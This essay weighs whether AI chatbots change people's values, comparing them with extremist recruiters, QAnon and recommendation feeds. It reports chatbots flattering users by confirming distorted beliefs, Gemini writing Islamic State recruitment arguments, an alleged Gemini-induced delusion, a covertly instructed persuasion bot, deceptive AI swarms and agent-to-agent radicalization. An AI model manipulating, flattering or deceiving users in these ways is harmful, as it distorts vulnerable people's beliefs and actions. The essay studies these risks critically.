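| Of value judgments | The user leaves moral judgments to the AI | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
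| Of actions | The user leaves personal decisions to the AI | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

About one conversation in 2,100 showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended. The distorted actions were often messages that Claude had drafted and the user regretted sending, and some users wrote "It wasn't me" afterward.

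The proposed mechanism fits what the researchers saw. Claude seldom invented falsehoods. More often, users sought confirmation, received it in words such as "CONFIRMED," and built further claims on it. In most groups of such conversations, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, so training models on such ratings may make the problem worse.

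The finding that no value judgments had been distorted is not reassuring, because the method could hardly have detected any. The researchers looked for regret or resentment within the same conversation, but a person whose values had really changed would approve of the new ones and have nothing to regret. Asking a chatbot "am I wrong?" about a quarrel also doesn't amount to a change in values, any more than asking a friend does.

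The low rates are also uncertain. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so this is a weak check on something so rare. If Claude wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. But the count would miss people who acted on a false belief and never mentioned it again.

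OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Nicholls and colleagues. With 900 million users, that would be about 630,000 people. But with so many users, ChatGPT will have many who would develop psychosis or mania even if they never used a chatbot. The estimate doesn't show how many people would have stayed well without ChatGPT.

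Individual cases leave the same question open. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin, who studied 17 reported cases with colleagues, describes the effect as "a sort of echo chamber for one." *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that most cases begin with everyday use and drift gradually, but that nobody has yet established that the chatbots cause the illness. Some of the people had earlier psychiatric problems, used stimulants or had been sleeping badly, while others had no psychiatric history. The cases with no psychiatric history are better evidence that chatbots influenced the users, although people with no such history can also develop psychosis without a chatbot's influence.

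Most of these delusions are not extremist. People typically come to believe that they have a spiritual mission, that the AI is conscious, or that it loves them. These are beliefs about facts, and the person's earlier values may still be intact when such a belief fades with treatment, as Chail's belief in Sarai did after he began antipsychotic medication.

### The spiral communities

In 2025, some users began sharing what their chatbots had written about consciousness, recursion and spiritual awakening. Nicholls and colleagues describe online "spiral" networks whose members treat such text as revelation, and cite an estimate that thousands of people take part. Members drew the doctrine from their chatbots, not from a human leader, and passed it on, much as QAnon's followers turned Q's posts into a story.

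QAnon followers all interpreted the same drops and had to wait for new ones. A member of a spiral network can get new revelations from a chatbot at any hour, and they will fit whatever that person already believes. This could split a community into thousands of private belief systems. The community may hold together because many members use the same few models, which tend to produce similar text for people who ask similar questions. Someone who finds that a stranger's chatbot has written about the same spiral might take this as independent confirmation, even though both texts came from the same source.

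These conversations are no longer entirely closed, since other people read the results. But readers who have had the same experience with their own chatbots are unlikely to object, and their interest may encourage a member to keep talking to the chatbot.

The networks are the nearest thing so far to a leaderless movement with doctrine written by AI, but they are tiny compared with QAnon. Many members may just be curious about whether machines can be conscious. Nicholls and colleagues suggest only that people exploring such ideas can easily lose touch with reality. The estimate of thousands counts participants and doesn't show how many of them changed their beliefs or values.

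## The argument from these cases to AI-driven value change, and the objections to it

In 2018, years before ChatGPT, a writer on AI safety described how AI might change people's values by accident. Image-recognition software often fails on pictures unlike those it learned from, and human values might likewise guide people well only in familiar conditions. An AI built to help people could give them irresistible entertainment, or moral arguments that were very persuasive but wrong. The writer also expected people to use AI to manipulate others on purpose. Manipulating people seemed easier than protecting them from it, because it is easy to check whether someone has accepted a value but hard to teach software the difference between manipulation and useful discussion.

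A 2021 essay on AI persuasion found no clear examples of easy, large-scale ways to influence people, but its author thought that friends and partners probably influence each other a great deal. The time it takes limits this kind of influence. An AI companion might therefore affect someone's opinions as much as a charismatic partner would, with a company or government choosing the opinions. The author still rated this threat about a tenth as great as the more common worry that AI systems will pursue their own goals and escape human control.

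Two later papers describe possible mechanisms. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) compare the feedback loop between a chatbot and a vulnerable user to a *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that in the classic form a psychotic person passes a delusion to someone else, and a chatbot is not psychotic. That is a fair criticism of the name, but the loop doesn't require the chatbot to believe anything. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in January 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that groups of AI-controlled accounts could imitate whole communities.

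Combined with the older cases, these ideas suggest an argument with three premises:

- Remote contact can change people's values without force.
- In the older cases, the main limits were who opted in, how much personal attention each person got and whether a community formed.
- AI loosens those limits.

If all three are true, AI should change more people's values than the older movements did.

### How well the premises hold

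Remote contact can change some people's values, if the stories of Alex and Abu Islam are roughly accurate. But nobody measured their values before and after, and the studies of QAnon, YouTube and social media feeds measured other things. The older cases are therefore much better evidence that remote contact sometimes changes values than that it often does.

One experiment with chatbots came closer to measuring values. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 mostly young people in Hong Kong rate from 1 to 9 how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. The participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later it was 6.8. When it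 argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and two weeks later it was 4.7. Ratings of four other acts hardly changed after conversations unrelated to morality.

The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time. Ratings of the other four acts started near the middle, so they are a poor check for this drift, though Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out as the explanation. The paper's title also overstates the result. Someone who judges one manager less harshly may have thought of an excuse for him and still care about fairness as much as before.

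The older cases also give mixed support to the idea that a lack of personal attention limited these movements. Alex received thousands of hours of it, but most QAnon followers received almost none from Q and came to believe anyway, so attention seems to be one route to conversion among several. Nor is it clear how many more people would have converted with more attention. Suppose a million people come across a movement, and recruiters have time to convert 50 of them. If 1,000 of the million would convert after months of personal attention, an AI that could talk to everyone would produce 20 times as many converts as the recruiters. If only 60 would ever convert, it would produce ten more. Without a count of the recruiters' failures, nobody can say which is closer to the truth.

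AI has clearly reduced the human effort needed to give people individual attention. A chatbot can talk to millions of people at any hour, and some models have complied when told to do a recruiter's work. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when prompted to persuade someone to join Islamic State, wrote empathic and coercive arguments for doing so.

But an hour of a chatbot's attention may influence someone less than an hour of Faisal's. Alex begged her online friends to keep her because they could leave. As Dohnány and colleagues point out, a chatbot carries no such risk of rejection, and a user who dislikes its manner can give it new instructions or start again. They think this could draw socially anxious people away from human company, which is a real danger. But it also means the chatbot can't easily make its approval depend on what the user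 believes, as Alex's friends did.

### Comparing the cases

| | Islamic State recruiters | QAnon | Recommendation systems | AI chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects in | Mostly sympathizers, some curious strangers | Mostly people whom the story already suited | Nearly everyone, but few watch extreme content | More than a billion people, mostly for other reasons |
| Personal attention | Hours a day for some targets | Little from Q, some from other followers | None | As much as the user wants |
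| Community | A small group around the target | Large and active | None of its own | Usually none |
| User's part in building the doctrine | Small | Large | Small | Often large |
| Opposing voices | Recruiters tried to cut them off | Followers heard them but explained them away | Fewer for people with strong tastes | Depends on the model and the user |
| Ease of exit | Easy, but at the cost of friends | Easy, but sometimes at the cost of friends | Very easy | Easy, except for people who become attached |
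| Who directs the content | Members with a clear aim | Q and promoters in part, followers in part | Software that predicts engagement | Developers in part, users in part |

Chatbots combine the patient attention of a recruiter with the chance to participate that QAnon gave its followers. A user can spend hours developing a theory with a chatbot that answers every message, and may then feel that he discovered the theory himself. None of the older cases offered both on this scale. But most chatbots have no movement behind them, so a user who has built a private theory with one often has nothing to join. Islamic State, by contrast, could tell a convert where to go and whom to marry.

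The difference in self-selection could matter even more. People who use AI to fix code or plan a holiday have not chosen to hear about an ideology, so self-selection protects them less than it protected people who never looked for jihadist videos. But because they come for such tasks, most of their conversations have little to do with values. Sharma and colleagues found that about 40% of the Claude conversations they studied concerned software development, and fewer than 1% of those had even a moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, judgments or actions. The share was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

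The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* (June 2026) argues that chatbots can start radicalization, not just assist it. Its example is Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old in Florida who used Google's Gemini for travel planning and writing help. According to a lawsuit by his family, the chatbot later convinced him that federal agents were watching him and sent him to Miami International Airport to destroy a truck, which never appeared. He killed himself soon afterward. Google replied that the conversations were part of a lengthy role-play. If the lawsuit is accurate, Gavalas had not gone looking for such beliefs, which makes his case more worrying than that of Chail, who had planned to kill the Queen before he downloaded Replika. But the lawsuit gives only one side's account, and it describes delusions more than a change in what Gavalas cared about.

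### Swarms and artificial communities

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with lasting identities and memories. The agents coordinate towards shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, and can work across platforms with little human oversight. Older bot networks mostly repeated the same messages on a schedule, which made them easier to detect.

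The main risk the paper describes is false consensus. People often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it. If 50 strangers in different groups independently reach the same conclusion, their agreement is some evidence for it. But that agreement is no better evidence than one person's opinion if one operator runs all 50 accounts, and readers can't tell when this is happening.

Earlier fake accounts achieved little. On Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content from Russia's Internet Research Agency, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think the operation was limited by its reliance on human staff, and that AI could remove this limit. This is only partly convincing, because the figures also suggest that few people came across the content at all. A larger supply might just have reached the same people more often.

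A swarm of AI accounts might have more effect on one lonely person than on an electorate. Several dozen accounts kept Alex company, but the people running them had to spend their own time doing it. With AI, one operator could give thousands of people that many artificial friends, who could praise them, argue with them and threaten to leave. Each person would then have a community and a fear of being rejected by it, which an ordinary chatbot doesn't provide. But the friends could never meet them in person, and the accounts would have to stay online long enough to form a bond, which Islamic State's supporters found increasingly hard on Twitter.

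### Simulations in which both sides are AI

Experiments that try to radicalize people would be unethical, so some researchers have used models in place of people. Dohnány and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a user with some degree of paranoia and another play a chatbot whose personality ranged from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. The two discussed a worrying event at work for ten turns. Over 300 simulations, each side's paranoia increased the other's.

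*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 3,309 target agents, each given the traits of a real respondent to an American survey. An influencer agent found a belief that mattered to the target, then spent 30 turns trying to make the target more extreme about either that belief (called "resonance") or an unimportant one, such as "Mountains are more inspiring than beaches" (called "persuasion"). In control conversations, the influencer discussed the same beliefs neutrally.

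Every five turns, the target answered questions about how much the belief mattered, how it felt about supporters and opponents, how much money and time it would give, and whether it would accept violent protest or go to war. For each answer, the researchers calculated:

*advantage of resonance = (resonance − its control) − (persuasion − its control)*

If resonance raised a score by 0.8 more than its control, and persuasion by 0.5 more than its control, resonance's advantage would be 0.3. The actual advantage was positive on every measure. Resonance also made targets' related beliefs more extreme, while their answers about the unimportant belief changed much less.

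This fits the older cases, where it seemed easier to strengthen a belief than to create one. But it is very weak evidence about people. Persuasion increased the targets' average willingness to go to war even when the belief at issue was as trivial as the one about mountains, and few humans would react that way. The main experiment used one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and rewording the question about war changed the results. Seckin and colleagues say that the study does not show how vulnerable humans are. It is more relevant to AI agents that act for people, since someone might talk such an agent into spending its owner's money.

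### Are people too hard to persuade?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks mass persuasion mostly fails. In *Not Born Yesterday*, he argues that people have mechanisms of "open vigilance" that check whether a claim is plausible, whether the arguments are good and whether the source deserves trust. His reasoning is partly evolutionary. Communication lasts only if listeners benefit on average, so if our ancestors had been easy to mislead, they would have evolved to stop listening.

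In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Mercier applied this to AI. The internet already holds far more articles than anyone could read, so a machine that writes thousands more doesn't solve the propagandist's main problem of getting attention. If AI makes every side's material more engaging, no side gains an advantage. And if people learn that slick videos and arguments are easy to fake, they will probably stop being persuaded by them.

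Much of the older evidence supports Mercier. Few of the prisoners Lifton studied converted, and the slanted recommendations in Liu and colleagues' study hardly moved opinions. Alex talked with Faisal for months but did not go to Austria when it became clear what Alex would lose by going. Mercier also notes that people with real evidence of a conspiracy at work tend to keep quiet out of fear, while conspiracy theorists openly accuse supposedly all-powerful agencies of murder. This suggests that many conspiracy theorists don't hold these beliefs the way they hold beliefs about their own safety.

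But Mercier also told 80,000 Hours that repeated conversations with family, friends and colleagues do change minds, and he credits them with leading many people to accept gay marriage over several decades. He said such conversations work when the other person gives no reason for distrust and can exchange arguments, but that it is hard to imagine how to scale them up. Chatbots have since scaled up at least the exchange of arguments. They also don't need to compete for attention as an article does, because the user starts the conversation.

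Vigilance may also work less well against a source that is usually right. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that trusting an AI will normally be in the user's interest, so the user needs to notice the exceptions. A person who has checked a chatbot's answers about tax and medicine a hundred times has good reason to stop checking. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts Mercier's claim that people are discriminating but doubts that this makes successful deception rare. Mercier's case therefore counts strongly against sudden mass conversion by strangers, but less against gradual influence by an adviser that has earned trust.

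He also makes a good point about personalized persuasion. People like to discuss what they have read, and many pick up opinions from others who follow the news, so an argument that suits only one person may not spread further. A chatbot could convert many people separately without starting a movement like QAnon, which grew because followers had the same Q drops to talk about.

### Small effects, rival influences and correction

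Most studies of media found small effects on attitudes, or none. One reply is that the studies were too short, since values change slowly and the longest feed experiment lasted six months. Another is that the asymmetry on X shows how an experiment can miss an influence that has already changed people's attitudes. Both replies are sound, but they only explain how the studies could have missed an effect and are not evidence that there was one.

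Rare effects are a more serious problem for the skeptics. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the rate they found for Claude, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Most of these would not change anyone's values, but a harm too rare for any experiment to detect could still affect many people.

Skeptics can also argue that rival influences cancel out, as they often do in election campaigns. This depends on the influences being independent. Suppose 10,000 human advisers each lean left or right by a random amount, typically five points on some scale. Their average lean will typically be only 0.05 points, because most of the leans cancel. If one AI model replaces all of them, every client might get the same five-point lean. Competing models would reduce the problem, but only if they don't share the same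 leanings. Even when influences cancel, the average may stay the same while individuals change drastically, as when a thousand people become fascists and a thousand become violent revolutionaries.

Well-meaning groups also can't necessarily cancel out malicious swarms with their own. Schroeder and colleagues argue that outrage and fear spread better than civil discussion, and that honest groups can't use impersonation and deceit. Their argument may hold for public posts, but it is less convincing for private conversation, where evidence has led many people to abandon conspiracy theories.

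Chatbots' ability to correct beliefs is the best reason to doubt the most pessimistic version of the argument. Costello and colleagues' chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories, Claude calmed simulated extremists in one test, and even Sarai's remark that Chail's purpose was to live helped to stop him. Patient attention from an inexpensive chatbot can pull people out of extremism as well as into it. Which happens more often will depend partly on developers and partly on users' choices. Dohnány and colleagues warn that people may prefer chatbots that agree with them, so those who most need correction may be the least likely to get it. On present evidence, AI could plausibly increase value change without making people more extreme on balance.

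### Whether an endorsed change can be corruption

Proving that someone's values changed would not show that anything had gone wrong, because the person may be glad of the change. A Cardiff University blog post describes an everyday version of this problem, in which someone deciding whether to have a child expects parenthood to change their values. They could decide by their present values or their later ones, which may lead to different choices.

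An AI adviser can also affect which values a person ends up with. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives the example of an assistant that influences Alice towards eating unhealthy food without guilt, an influence she later endorses. The assistant has served her well by the standard of her final preferences, but her later approval isn't enough to justify what it did. If it were, the most thorough manipulation would be the easiest to justify, because the person manipulated would no longer object.

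Rejecting later approval altogether is no better. A man who leaves a racist movement after long conversations with a friend will endorse the change, and most people would think he is right to. One explanation is that he is now better informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts that some changes are like this, but argues that in a genuine change of values, the new preferences are not in any sense more informed or rational than the old ones. Others reply that a person's deepest values never change, and that what looks like a change is a new view of how to serve them. That reply is hard to refute, which also makes it little help in judging a particular case.

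Many writers therefore look at how the change happened. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* argues that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones, since an AI that froze everyone's values would also do harm. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) reports Colburn's argument that unconscious influence violates autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. It also suggests asking people in advance what they want for themselves, including which ways of changing their preferences they would accept. Sharma and colleagues ask whether a judgment is authentic to the person's own values, and add that deferring to someone else is not necessarily inauthentic.

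These tests give different answers in the older cases. Alex's friends steered her away from a mosque where she would have heard other Muslims' views, which counts against them whether or not she was later grateful for her new faith. QAnon followers are harder to fault on Colburn's test, because many could explain every step of their "research." The problem was mostly poor reasoning. Teng and colleagues' participants did not know that the chatbot was instructed to change their ratings, so the influence would fail Colburn's test even where it improved their judgments.

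A reasonable standard is whether the person knew who was trying to influence them and why, could hear serious objections, and could leave or change course without losing everything. This would rule out much of what Islamic State's recruiters did and allow most honest argument. But it is not neutral, because it depends on the assumption that exposure to objections is good for people. Suppose a young man from a devout family spends years discussing religion with an honest chatbot that presents every side, and gradually loses his faith. His parents might say the chatbot corrupted him by repeatedly raising doubts, while he might be grateful to have heard them.
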